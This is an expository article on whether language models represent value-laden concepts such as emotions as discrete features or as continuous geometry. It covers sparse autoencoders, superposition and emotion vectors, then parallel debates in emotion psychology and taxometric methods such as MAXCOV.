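# Discrete features or continuous geometry for value-laden concepts in language models

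## What do "discrete feature" and "continuous geometry" mean?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To make each prediction, the model computes many numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. Many of them describe the inside of a model as a list of separate features, such as one for anger, one for cruelty and one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Others think that related concepts lie on continuous shapes, where anger shades into rage much as orange shades into red, and that the separate features come from the researchers' tools. Psychologists have had much the same argument about human emotion for decades.

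### Activations, directions and probes

At each of its layers, a model computes a vector for each token, usually thousands of numbers long. This vector, called the activation, is a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction is a fixed line in this space, and how far an activation extends along the line can represent how strongly a concept is present.

The idea that models store concepts as directions goes back to word vectors, where taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" lands near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave it the form that made it popular, the linear representation hypothesis. Under the hypothesis an activation $x$ is a weighted sum,

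$$x = z_1a_1 + z_2a_2 + \dots + z_ma_m,$$

in which each $a_i$ is the direction belonging to one feature (a property that the model itself represents) and $z_i$ is the strength of that feature in the text at hand. The activation for a sentence about an angry customer in Paris would be some amount of anger, plus some amount of Paris, and so on.

The strength of this claim depends on whether it covers all features or only some. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the strong version, in which every feature is a direction, has counterexamples, such as the circle in which some models arrange the days of the week. The weak version, in which only some features need to be directions, is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that it doesn't cover the counterexample. Lee and colleagues propose that anyone making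 such a claim should name the model, layer, feature and data.

Researchers usually test these claims with a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained on labelled examples to read a property from a model's activations. The results depend heavily on which property the probe is meant to read. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for black versus white stones were right only 62 to 75% of the time, while probes for "my" versus "your" stones reached 99%. So when a probe for anger does badly, the model may represent anger in some curved form, or it may divide emotions into different categories from the ones the probe tests for.

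Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present. To test whether the model uses it, researchers use steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations and seeing how its behaviour changes. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did both with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average over all the emotions. Each resulting "emotion vector" works as a probe, by measuring how far an activation extends along it, and as a steering vector, by adding it to the activations. When the model had to choose between pairs of activities, adding the "hostile" vector on the words describing an activity lowered that activity's preference score (an Elo rating) by 303 points on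 average, while adding "blissful" raised it by 212.

### More features than dimensions

If every feature's direction had to be perpendicular to every other's, a layer with 4,000 dimensions could hold only 4,000 features, far too few for everything that text can be about. Elhage and colleagues used toy networks to show that a layer can store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. They gave a network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rare, the network stored extra ones along directions that were no longer perpendicular. Superposition causes interference, since the presence of one feature looks like a faint presence of its neighbours, but the interference stays low as long as few features are active together.

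Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show that if at most $k$ of $m$ features are active in any one text, on the order of $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough for linear probes to recover every feature. Because $m$ enters only through its logarithm, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. A model therefore has room to give irritation, anger and rage a direction each, so capacity is no argument against separate units. Garg and colleagues also prove that features with highly correlated directions can still be read separately, provided that each feature's direction is nearly perpendicular to the probes for the others. Irritation and anger may therefore be two features even if they point almost the same way.

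### The sparse autoencoder

Superposition leaves a practical problem. The directions outnumber the dimensions and nobody has a list of them. The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an attempt to learn the list from data. In the design that *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out, an encoder turns the activation $x$ into a vector $z$ in which most entries should be zero:

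$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x}$. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, with an activation strength of its own and a direction of its own, the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The usual training objective, which *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for these networks, states in its standard form, is to minimise

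$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1.$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and it rewards a dictionary that loses nothing. The right-hand term adds up the strengths of all the active latents, and it rewards short descriptions: few latents, at low strengths. The number $\lambda$ sets how much brevity is worth. (Decoder directions have a fixed length. Otherwise training could dodge the penalty by shrinking the strengths and stretching the directions.)

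This objective has no term for meaning. It penalizes the number of dictionary entries in use at one time, but not the total number. *SAEBench* describes the extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE that uses a single latent for each activation. Such an SAE could reconstruct perfectly and explain nothing, like a dictionary with a separate word for every sentence. A latent is therefore only a candidate for a feature.

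### Value-laden concepts

Some concepts both describe and evaluate. Someone who calls an act cruel is saying that it causes suffering, which the person doing it enjoys or is indifferent to, and is also condemning it. Other examples are desperation among the emotions, fairness and betrayal in morality, and abuse and exploitation among harms. These are the concepts that a developer would most like to find inside a model.

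Value-laden concepts also look the least natural as a list of separate entries. Many cases fall between teasing and bullying, or between persuasion and manipulation, while few things fall between the Golden Gate Bridge and anything else. People disagree about where to draw the line partly because the choice has important consequences. This doesn't prove that a model represents such concepts continuously, since it could learn two distinct categories from people who disagree about the boundary.

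### Three questions in one word

To ask whether a concept is "discrete" in a model is to ask at least three things, and the answers can come apart.

One question is whether the model has separate units, such as one direction for anger and another for rage, each with its own strength. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give this view its strongest form in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume an exact version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which each text activates at most $K$ features and every combination of $K$ features appears in sufficiently varied strengths. Under these assumptions, they prove that the dictionary of features is essentially unique. A rival dictionary with fewer entries that still reproduces every activation must use at least twice as many of them for some text. If the assumptions hold, the units are a property of the model, not an artefact of the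 tool used to find them. Having a vector for each word is much weaker evidence of separate units. Sofroniew and colleagues have separate vectors for "annoyed", "irritated", "exasperated", "angry", "furious", "irate" and "enraged" because their procedure produces one for any word on the list.

Another question is whether activations cluster, with empty space between the clusters. A model could have a dedicated unit for anger and still show no gaps, because texts express every degree of anger from none to extreme. Gaps could also appear without dedicated units if the collected texts happen to fall into separate groups. Sofroniew and colleagues sorted their emotion vectors into ten groups and found sensible ones, including a group with anger, hostility and frustration. But they used k-means, which returns the number of groups the user chooses, whether or not anything separates them. They also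 sorted averages for whole emotions, and an average over 1,200 stories about anger cannot show whether individual stories fill the space between anger and frustration.

The remaining question is whether a model's output changes smoothly or jumps when an activation moves smoothly from one concept towards another. Neither result would show whether the underlying representation is discrete or continuous. A model could represent harm by degrees and refuse a request once the degree passes some threshold, just as a thermostat measures a continuous temperature but only switches the heating on or off. Two separate units could also produce a gradual change in output if one faded out while the other faded in.

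### Amounts and kinds

The linear representation hypothesis allows for continuity, because a single direction can vary continuously in strength. When a user told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous dose, the "terrified" vector was more active in the model's later layers than when the dose was 1,000 mg. This is compatible with discrete features, since the increase can be read as more of the same feature.

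People, too, can rank words by amount very consistently. Mohammad (2017), in *Word Affect Intensities*, showed annotators four words at a time, asked which was associated with the most anger and which with the least, and turned the choices into scores from 0 to 1. Scores from one half of the annotations correlated at 0.91 with scores from the other half. "Outraged" scored 0.964 and "agitated" 0.630. But "brutality" scored 0.959, although it names a way of treating people and "outraged" describes a feeling. Words with nearly equal anger scores can therefore refer to quite different kinds of thing, and the dispute is over whether those kinds also vary smoothly.

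Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), explains the difference geometrically. Scaling an activation up along a ray from zero makes a concept more intense without changing its meaning. Changing the meaning requires changing the angle. If only certain angles are meaningful, the model has discrete features. If meaning changes gradually with the angle, the model has something like an infinite, continuous family of one-dimensional features, none privileged over its neighbors.

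Such a family is usually called a manifold. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for a curved, low-dimensional shape on which a model's activations appear to lie, with nearby points meaning similar things. The paper admits that the word is "partly hope", since real activations may not satisfy the mathematical definition. In this account, an activation is still a sum, but each term in the sum is a point on some manifold. If every manifold is a single ray, the account reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Supporters of the manifold view can therefore accept that some concepts are single directions, but they have to show that others are not.

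### Irritation, anger and rage

An invented example shows how hard the choice can be. Suppose that activations for angry texts lie in a plane once all other variation is removed. The horizontal coordinate is unpleasantness and the vertical one is arousal, meaning how worked up the person is. (*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports that emotion vectors form a rough circle in a similar plane.) Typical texts about irritation sit at (3, 1), about anger at (3, 2) and about rage at (3, 3).

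Three latents can reconstruct these points exactly, with each latent pointing from zero towards one point and only one latent active at a time. A single direction can also reconstruct them exactly, because all three states have an unpleasantness of 3 and differ only in one other amount, which is 1, 2 or 3. A path that winds through the plane and happens to pass through all three points can too.

Suppose a text about exasperation has an arousal of 1.5. If the three states differ only in amount, it lies at (3, 1.5). If they are separate units and only one can be active at once, it falls close to irritation or close to anger, and few such texts lie in between. If two units can be active together, the text may be half irritation and half anger, and that blend also lies at (3, 1.5). Position therefore can't distinguish the blend from the single direction, though an intervention might. Removing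 the anger latent's contribution from the blend leaves a faint irritation at (1.5, 0.5), whereas turning down the amount on the single direction gives irritation at full strength.

A curved path could instead run through (3.4, 1.5). Exasperation would then be more unpleasant than either of its neighbours, which one could not predict from any amount or even blend of the other states. Olah suggests a similar test for the days of the week. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence of a real continuum.

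However, a dictionary can fit the surprising point (3.4, 1.5) after the fact by adding the irritation latent at 77% of its usual strength to the anger latent at 37%. The single-direction account can also fit it if unpleasantness is allowed to rise to 3.4, but the account then describes a plane. Bhalla and colleagues point out that an SAE that reconstructs well must have preserved the geometry somehow, and the open question is how the SAE has organised it.

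When two descriptions reconstruct an activation equally well, training favors the one with the lower sparsity penalty. Describing anger with one dedicated latent incurs a penalty of about 3.6, the distance from zero to (3, 2), while describing it as 3 units of unpleasantness plus 2 of arousal incurs 5. A dedicated latent also has the lower penalty for irritation and for rage, so training can favor covering the region with local latents (researchers call this tiling) if the SAE has latents to spare, even if the model represents only the plane. With few latents, training can instead favor reusable ones. Peng and colleagues imagine someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree", then has no concise way to mention a tree standing alone. By the same reasoning, a small dictionary should contain latents for unpleasantness and arousal, which can also describe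 grief and excitement, rather than three that are useful only for anger.

So the position of exasperation is informative only before the dictionary is refitted. A larger dictionary trained on many exasperated texts may well learn an exasperation latent that points straight at (3.4, 1.5). Reconstruction is then perfect again, and the same question arises for whatever lies between irritation and exasperation.

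## Are human emotions categories or dimensions?

Psychologists who study emotion have proposed as few as two dimensions and as many as 27 varieties. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* (Lin, Han and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the disagreement to the stimuli, tasks and algorithms researchers chose. Some of it also arises because researchers study different things and call them all emotion. Facial signals, for example, could fall into categories even if feelings do not. Paul Ekman studied facial signals, James Russell mostly studied the meanings of words, and Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner studied how people label their own reactions to videos.

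### Basic emotions

According to Ekman's basic emotion theory, a few emotions (usually listed as anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) are separate products of evolution, and each prepares a person to deal with a particular kind of problem. For example, fear protects against harm, and disgust makes people reject harmful substances. In its classical form, the theory predicts that each basic emotion has its own pattern of experience, bodily change and brain activity.

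The best-known evidence comes from a village in the highlands of New Guinea, where Ekman showed people photographs of the six expressions. *Mapping the passions* (Cowen, 2019) describes how villagers heard a short story about an emotional situation and picked the matching face from three photographs. They were right 80 to 90% of the time, against 33% for guessing, and other researchers have replicated the basic result at least 140 times.

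But the task let the villagers report only a category, which can hide near agreement. In Cowen's example, one person sees 55% anger and 45% sadness in a face, and another sees 45% anger and 55% sadness. If each may use only one word, they will give different answers. Critics have also found that the label people choose for a face can change with the context.

Jaak Panksepp arrived at a list of basic emotions without relying on language, by directly stimulating the brains of non-human animals. If stimulating different sites produces different emotional behaviour, that is good evidence for separate brain systems. It is weaker evidence for gaps between emotions, because separate systems, like separate units in a language model, could be active at any strength and in any mixture.

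Han and Adolphs (2024), in *A shared structure for emotion experiences from narratives, videos, and everyday life*, tested whether the emotions people report fall into separate groups. They selected the clearest examples of the six basic emotions from stories, videos and daily life, and had an algorithm group the examples by their ratings. The groups matched the six emotions only imperfectly, though happiness and surprise each formed a clearer group than the negative emotions did. This counts against the prediction that emotional experiences fall into separate groups, but it can't rule out separate brain systems behind the reports.

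### Valence and arousal

In 1980 Russell published the circumplex model. He had people sort emotion words into piles by similarity, then used multidimensional scaling, which places similar items close together on a map. The words formed a rough circle on two axes, one running from unpleasant to pleasant (valence) and the other from calm to activated (arousal). Excitement, for instance, is pleasant and activated, while sadness is unpleasant and fairly inactive. Russell and others later called a person's position on these axes at a given moment "core affect" and treated it as the raw material of every emotional experience.

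The main evidence for the model is that different studies repeatedly find its two axes. Lin and colleagues note that studies which disagree about the total number of dimensions usually agree on the first few, and these often correspond to valence and arousal. Han and Adolphs found both axes in reactions to 150 short narratives and 998 videos, and in more than 10,000 reports from everyday life during 2020. The correlations among the rating scales also followed a very similar pattern across the three sources.

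An old objection to dimensional models is that they place fear and anger close together, because both are unpleasant and highly aroused, even though frightened people and angry people tend to do opposite things. *On the Importance of Both Dimensional and Discrete Models of Emotion* (Harmon-Jones, Harmon-Jones and Summerell, 2017) reviews evidence that anger mostly goes with approach and fear with avoidance. Infants as young as two months show angry faces when a reward they have been getting stops. Rats in an attacking mood will cross an electrified grid to fight, whereas a frightened animal tries to flee and attacks only if it can't escape.

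The objection is a strong one against using only two dimensions, but it is much weaker evidence that emotions are categories, because a third dimension running from approach to avoidance would separate fear from anger. Lin and colleagues list a study of emotion words in three languages that found four dimensions, including power, which would presumably separate them too. However, Harmon-Jones and colleagues point out that fear and disgust differ in kind although both are unpleasant and motivate avoidance. If every such pair requires another dimension, the space could end up with nearly as many dimensions as there are names for emotions.

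### Constructed emotion

A defender of core affect can also reply that fear and anger may feel alike at that level and differ in what the person takes to be going on. Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion develops this idea. It proposes that the brain makes each episode of emotion by using learned concepts to interpret the state of the body in its situation and to predict what to do next. A pounding heart and tension might become anger when someone jumps a queue, and fear on a dark street. On this view, "anger" names a varied set of episodes that people have learned to group together, and these episodes need not all share a single bodily or neural pattern.

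This is a good explanation of why one emotion takes so many forms, and why the same face can look angry in one setting and disgusted in another. But Ma and Kragel (2026) observe in *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system* that theories of this type don't specify the format in which the brain stores knowledge about emotions, and so don't explain why the circumplex appears so consistently across tasks and individuals.

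Agreement between cultures raises a similar problem. Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, had 5,833 people in six countries imitate photographed expressions and rate what each one meant, in four languages. They trained a neural network to predict these meanings from the facial movements alone. It found 28 dimensions of expression, with strong evidence that 21 of them were universal. A constructionist can answer that people everywhere learn their concepts from similar situations, such as losing a parent or winning a fight. All the participants also had webcams and internet access, so they may have learned some of their concepts from the same films.

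### Many categories joined by gradients

Cowen and Keltner's semantic space theory conflicts with both basic emotion theory and constructionism. The summary paper *Semantic Space Theory* describes emotions as blends of more than 20 distinct kinds that have no sharp boundaries and do not reduce to valence and arousal. The main evidence on felt emotion comes from *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients* (Cowen and Keltner, 2017), which collected people's reactions to 2,185 short videos.

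Cowen and Keltner (2018) resolve the title's apparent contradiction in *Clarifying the Conceptualization, Dimensionality, and Structure of Emotion* by separating three questions. Dimensionality is the number of varieties needed to describe how emotional responses differ. Structure is how the responses spread out along those dimensions, in clusters or in gradients. Conceptualization is whether names such as "awe" or general scales such as valence describe the responses better. The number 27 counts dimensions, not clusters. A video can produce any mixture of the 27, and the videos formed gradients, such as one from anxiety through fear and horror to disgust.

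The names viewers gave their emotions largely captured the information in their ratings on 14 general scales, including valence, arousal and safety, but the ratings left much of the variation in the names unexplained. For example, viewers may reliably report awe at one video and amusement at another even if the two are equally pleasant and equally exciting.

The weak point of Cowen and Keltner's study is its list of emotions. They took 34 emotions from the taxonomies of prominent theorists, searched the internet for videos likely to produce them, and offered viewers the same 34 as possible answers. Barrett and colleagues objected that the analysis would mainly show how well the answers fit categories chosen in advance. Cowen and Keltner replied that their method estimates the number of dimensions from the data. It does, but the list limits what it can find. The method could have returned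 five dimensions or fifteen, but not more than 34, and it could not have found a variety of emotion that no combination of the listed words describes. A second analysis, which matched the category judgements against viewers' free descriptions, partly answers the objection.

### How the same videos gave 27 dimensions and 3

Han and Adolphs used 998 of the same videos and concluded that three dimensions were enough. Lin and colleagues, who include Han and Adolphs, use the two studies to show how much a result can depend on method.

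The studies differ first in how people answered. Cowen and Keltner asked viewers of each video to tick every category that applied, out of 34. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain*, which reanalysed these data, reports that 9 to 17 people judged each video. The analysis used the share of viewers who ticked each category. In Han and Adolphs's study, each participant in a session rated about 100 videos on a single scale from 1 to 7, and different people provided the ratings on the other scales. The 28 scales included names of emotions, valence and arousal, and properties such as how long an emotion persists. Five proved unreliable, which left 23.

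Lin and colleagues warn that rating tasks can inflate the associations between emotions, because people must answer on every scale they are assigned. A frightening film will probably get fairly high scores for fear, worry and disgust, but a viewer given a list of words to tick may tick only "horror". Neighbouring emotions therefore tend to look more distinct when people tick words than when they rate scales.

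The studies also differ in what their methods look for. Put the average judgements from half of the viewers in a table $X$, with a row for each video and a column for each category, and those from the other half in a table $Y$. A candidate dimension is a set of weights $\alpha$ on the columns, so that $X\alpha$ gives every video one score. Principal component analysis, the standard technique, looks for the weights that maximise

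$$\mathrm{Var}(X\alpha).$$

Cowen and Keltner's technique, split-half canonical correlation analysis, instead maximises

$$\mathrm{Corr}(X\alpha, Y\beta),$$

where $\beta$ is a set of weights for the other half. Variance is large when videos differ a lot along a dimension. Correlation ignores how much they differ and depends only on whether the two halves of the audience agree about which videos score higher.

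Han and Adolphs mainly used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying factors that make several scales rise and fall together. Viewers might agree very well about which videos produce awe, even though awe varies independently of everything else they report. Factor analysis would then find no awe factor, because no other scale shares awe's variance. It would group that variance with the variance peculiar to single scales, which also includes measurement error. Barrett and colleagues had recommended counting only components with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning those that explain more than one scale's worth of variance. This rule would also drop awe, because a scale unrelated to all the others has an eigenvalue of exactly 1. Split-half correlation would keep awe, because the awe ratings match across the two halves.

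Finally, each team had to decide how many dimensions to keep. Han and Adolphs kept three factors, which they interpreted as valence, arousal and "generalizability", roughly how wide a range of situations can set an emotion off. These explained 41%, 24% and 15% of the variance the scales shared, and a fourth factor would have raised the total only from 81% to 83%. Even so, the data did not determine the number. Six standard statistical rules gave answers of one, four or six factors. When Han and Adolphs fitted the model to half of the data and tested it on the other half, anything from two to four factors looked reasonable. They rejected the fourth factor, which concerned safety, because it became unstable when they left out some of the scales.

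Cowen and Keltner kept every dimension on which viewers agreed more than chance would predict, however little variance it explained. Han and Adolphs applied a similar rule to their own ratings, using a related technique that maximises the covariance between two sets of judgements, and found 16 significant dimensions in the ratings of the videos.

| Judgements | Reason for keeping a dimension | Categories or scales | Dimensions kept |
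|---|---|---|---|
| Ticked categories, 2,185 videos | People agree on it reliably | 34 | 27 |
| Ratings from 1 to 7, 998 videos | People agree on it reliably | 23 | 16 |
| The same ratings | It adds substantially to the variance explained and is stable | 23 | 3 |

The step from 3 to 16 dimensions comes entirely from the analysis, since the videos, viewers and scales were the same. It comes mostly from the stopping rule, because the first three of the 16 dimensions were almost identical to the three factors. The step from 16 to 27 has more possible causes, but one is that 23 scales cannot yield 27 separate linear dimensions. Han and Adolphs's reliability rule kept 70% of the maximum possible number, and Cowen and Keltner's kept 79%. The comparison is rough because the two lists contain different sorts of item, but it suggests that much of the gap between 16 and 27 comes from the difference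 in list length.

A high count probably doesn't depend on yes-or-no answers. Brooks and colleagues also tested for reliability, and they found 28 dimensions of facial expression using intensity ratings from 0 to 100. However, their participants first chose from a list of 48 terms, so the task still partly involved picking categories. Brooks and colleagues also point out that small samples favour low-dimensional answers, because smaller differences stand out from the noise only when there are more viewers. A count based on reliability therefore depends partly on how much data the researchers collected, and Cowen sensibly calls 27 a lower bound.

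Lin and colleagues call both approaches defensible, and they are right, as long as it is clear what each number measures. Three dimensions account for most of the variation in what people report feeling, while twenty-seven is the number of distinctions people reliably draw when they name their feelings. The three dimensions are enough for a compact summary of how a film affects its audience, but not for telling whether viewers will call it awe-inspiring or funny. The reconstruction error used to train a sparse autoencoder also depends on variance, so failing to capture a rare distinction adds little to the error, even if the model makes that distinction reliably.

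The two teams largely agree on the separate question of clusters. Cowen and Keltner found fuzzy boundaries. Han and Adolphs had an algorithm sort the videos into 30 groups and compared these with the 30 emotions the videos were meant to produce. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the agreement was 0.08. They also measured the distance between every pair of videos in the space of ratings, since well-separated clusters should produce one hump of short distances and another of long ones. They found a single hump. For the stories they found two, but the second probably arose because the writers had aimed for a rough balance of positive and negative emotions. The distance test is also weak if there are many small clusters, because few pairs would belong to the same cluster (only about 3% with 30 clusters of equal size). Taxometric tests address the question more directly, since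 psychologists designed them to tell real categories from cuts on a continuum.

### Categories as regions of a space

If emotions lie in a continuous space, we still need to account for the categories people use for them. Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces does this by treating concepts as convex regions in a space defined by dimensions. A convex region contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points, so if two shades both count as red, every shade between them does too. Han and Adolphs suggest that emotion may resemble colour. Languages have many words for colours, but colour experience varies continuously along a few dimensions because the human eye has three kinds of colour receptor.

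One way to produce convex regions is to choose a typical case of each concept and assign every point to the nearest typical case. In the earlier invented example, irritation, anger and rage had arousals of 1, 2 and 3, so their borders would be at 1.5 and 2.5. Exasperation, at 1.5, lies on the border between irritation and anger. Even if exasperation were as common as anger, "anger" would still name a definite region.

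The theory rules out some arrangements. If people called two states anger but used a different word for the state halfway between them, anger would not be a convex region of that space. Either the concept has some other shape or the space lacks a dimension. A missing dimension may explain why fear and anger overlap in valence and arousal, since they could separate if the space also had an axis for approach and avoidance. But a space can be divided into convex regions in endless ways. "Moderately strong anger" could name one as well as "anger" does, so we can't tell from convexity which categories matter.

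Harmon-Jones and colleagues argue for describing emotions both as categories and as dimensions, and they compare emotions to birds. One can describe a bird by its size and how far it flies, but its species provides further information. Ancestry and breeding keep species separate, so a species label refers to more than a bird's measurements. Basic emotion theorists and constructionists disagree about whether anything comparable underlies "anger", so the comparison assumes a disputed point.

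### A map of emotion in the brain

Ma and Kragel looked for a continuous space in the brain, using an approach from research on navigation. As a rat moves around, some neurons in its entorhinal cortex, called grid cells, fire at regularly spaced points that form a triangular lattice. The lattice looks the same after a turn of 60 degrees. Brain scans of people navigating show a matching pattern, with similar activity for movements in directions 60 degrees apart. Similar patterns have appeared when people move through abstract spaces, so Ma and Kragel asked whether one would appear for movement through the space of valence and arousal.

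Ma and Kragel analysed scans from 18 people, who watched faces morph from one emotion to another and read pairs of phrases that moved between emotions in the same way. After each change, participants said whether valence or arousal had gone up, gone down or stayed the same, without knowing in advance which of the two they would have to judge. After the scan they rated every face and phrase. The average ratings gave each one a position on the map, and so gave each change a direction. Ma and Kragel estimated the orientation of the supposed grid from some of the scanning runs and tested it on others.

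In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain that helps people weigh up options, activity patterns were more alike for pairs of changes that both followed the grid (average correlation 0.080) than for pairs in which only one did (0.073). The difference was tiny but statistically significant, and it did not appear in tests for patterns that repeat three, four, five, seven or eight times in a full turn. It also remained after controlling for the particular emotions, faces and settings. A grid orientation estimated from phrases predicted the activity pattern for faces, and vice versa. When the map was rebuilt from ratings of seven emotion categories, however, only the prediction from phrases to faces worked.

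The entorhinal cortex, where grid cells were first found, showed no such signal. Ma and Kragel had not expected this, and note that the scanner signal from that region was weaker. The strength of the grid pattern also did not clearly depend on whether participants' judgements matched the average ratings, although a separate signal in the prefrontal region, which tracked the distance between two emotions, did predict those matches. Brain scans of this type also cannot show that the region is necessary for organising emotion knowledge, which would take an experiment that disrupts it.

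The study has a more basic limit as evidence about categories and dimensions. Participants were told to track valence and arousal, and the main analysis measured directions in the plane that those two scales define. A positive result therefore shows that the brain can organise knowledge about emotions along these dimensions when the task calls for it, but it can't show that there are only two. If fear and anger lie close together in that plane, moving from sadness to fear is nearly the same as moving from sadness to anger, and the brain must tell them apart by some other means.

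## How can a real category be told from an imposed one?

Just as easily as Ma and Kragel built valence and arousal into their study, other researchers can build in categories. They choose a few emotions, collect clear examples of each, and train a classifier, a program that learns to predict the emotion from a brain or body measurement. If its predictions beat chance, the researchers may conclude that the categories exist in the brain or body.

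A classifier can predict labels well even when the category is imposed. Suppose someone labels every adult over 175 cm "tall" and everyone else "short". Heights have no gap at 175 cm, but a classifier that sees only shoe sizes and arm lengths will still predict the labels far better than chance. It would do about as well with a cut at 170 cm. Its success shows that the measurements carry information about the labels, which is true of almost any cut on a continuum.

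### Three datasets with and without labels

Azari, Westlin and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization*, took three sets of emotion data and analysed each one twice. They trained a classifier with emotion labels, then had a clustering method group the same data without labels. (One of them is Lisa Feldman Barrett, whose theory of constructed emotion predicts that the two analyses will disagree.)

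The brain data came from 16 people who were scanned while imagining themselves in scenarios that experimenters had written to evoke happiness, sadness or fear. A neural network trained on five of each person's six scanning runs classified the emotions in the remaining run with 46% accuracy, against 33% by chance. Azari and colleagues clustered the data with a Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as a set of bell-shaped clouds. They chose the number of clusters with a criterion that balances fit against complexity and allows for a single cluster. This gave one cluster for eight people, two for six and three for the other two. Where there were several clusters, each mixed happy, sad and fearful trials, and the valence and arousal of the scenarios didn't explain the clusters either.

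A method may find no emotion categories because it is poor at detecting them. To test this, Azari and colleagues made artificial scans with three planted categories, and the method sorted 40% of the scans correctly even when the signal was implausibly weak. This is only partly reassuring, because the artificial scans contained only the categories and random noise, whereas real brains also have organised activity unrelated to emotion, such as following the words of a story. The method also began by compressing each scan into the few components with the most variance, which could have discarded a faint but reliable difference between fear and sadness. A preference for variance also helped produce 3 dimensions of emotion where another method found 27.

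For the bodily data, 46 people wore heart monitors for 14 days. Whenever the time between someone's heartbeats changed markedly while they were not moving, their phone prompted them to name what they were feeling. A network used six measures of heart activity to predict which of a person's three most common emotion words they had used, and it was right 47.1% of the time. Because people used some words more than others, Azari and colleagues estimated chance accuracy by shuffling the training labels and repeating the analysis 1,000 times, rather than assuming it was one third. The real accuracy fell in the top 5% of the results. An earlier clustering of the same data had found different numbers of clusters for different people. An emotion word was typically spread over several clusters, and a cluster typically contained several words.

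Azari and colleagues took their film data from Cowen and Keltner. They labeled each video with the emotion that most viewers had ticked and kept the 908 videos with the nine most common labels. A network given the average ratings on the 14 general scales predicted the right label 47% of the time, against 11% for guessing. Clustering the same ratings gave three groups, one of which contained videos of adoration, aesthetic appreciation, awe, nostalgia, romance and sexual desire. These emotions are all usually pleasant, so the clusters may have largely followed valence.

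Azari and colleagues see two possible explanations for the mismatch but can't distinguish between them with their data. One is that the emotion categories are real, but the clusters reflect stronger signals in the measurements, such as the time of day or what the participant ate for breakfast. The other is that "fear" names a varied population of episodes with no single pattern in common. A classifier could still succeed in that case, because experimenters tend to choose stereotypical examples of fear, which resemble each other in ways that episodes of fear in general do not.

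Failing to find clusters is therefore weak evidence against categories, but finding them is also only weak evidence for categories. A mixture model may need two bell curves to fit a single lopsided distribution, which makes one group look like two. Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026), in *Categories or dimensions?*, cite simulations in which common clustering methods found too many clusters in data with realistic distributions. Comparing how well different models fit may not settle the question either. Stamovlasis, Vaiopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *On the structure of psychoeducational constructs*, point out that many models with continuous variables have categorical equivalents that fit exactly as well. Researchers need a quantity that behaves differently depending on whether the underlying structure is categorical or continuous.

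### Meehl's test

The psychologist Paul Meehl suspected that vulnerability to schizophrenia was a taxon, a category with a real boundary, which a person either has or doesn't. Nobody could observe the vulnerability directly, but Meehl and his colleagues could measure indicators of it, such as answers to a questionnaire. They developed taxometric analysis, a family of tests based on the relations between these indicators.

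One of these tests is MAXCOV, short for "maximum covariance". Suppose we want to know whether anger is a taxon, and we have measured the urge to shout, muscle tension and thoughts of blame in many emotional episodes. We sort the episodes by the urge to shout and divide them into narrow windows, from weakest urge to strongest. Within each window we calculate the covariance of tension and blame, which is high when the two rise and fall together.

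If anger is a taxon, let $t$ be 1 for an angry episode and 0 for any other. Tension and blame are then

$$x = D_x t + e_x, \qquad y = D_y t + e_y,$$

where $D_x$ and $D_y$ are the differences between the average angry episode and the average other one, and $e_x$ and $e_y$ are everything else that affects the two indicators. (Constants don't affect the covariance, so they are left out.) The test assumes that $e_x$ and $e_y$ are unrelated, so that among angry episodes alone, or among the others alone, tension says nothing about blame. In a window where a fraction $p$ of the episodes are angry, the covariance is

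$$\mathrm{Cov}(x,y) = D_xD_y\,\mathrm{Var}(t) = p(1-p)\,D_xD_y.$$

With both differences equal to 2, it changes across the windows like this:

| Share of angry episodes in the window ($p$) | Covariance of tension and blame |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 |

Where the urge to shout is weakest, hardly any episodes are angry, and tension and blame vary for unrelated reasons. The same is true where the urge is strongest and almost all episodes are angry. In the middle, a tense episode is probably an angry one and so probably involves blame too, which makes tension and blame rise and fall together. The boundary between angry and other episodes lies where this association peaks.

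Now suppose anger is a dimension, with a strength $s$ that can take any value. Then $x = as + e_x$ and $y = bs + e_y$, and the covariance in a window is $ab\,\mathrm{Var}(s)$. If $s$ and the urge to shout have bell-shaped distributions and are linearly related, $s$ has the same spread in every narrow window, so the curve is flat.

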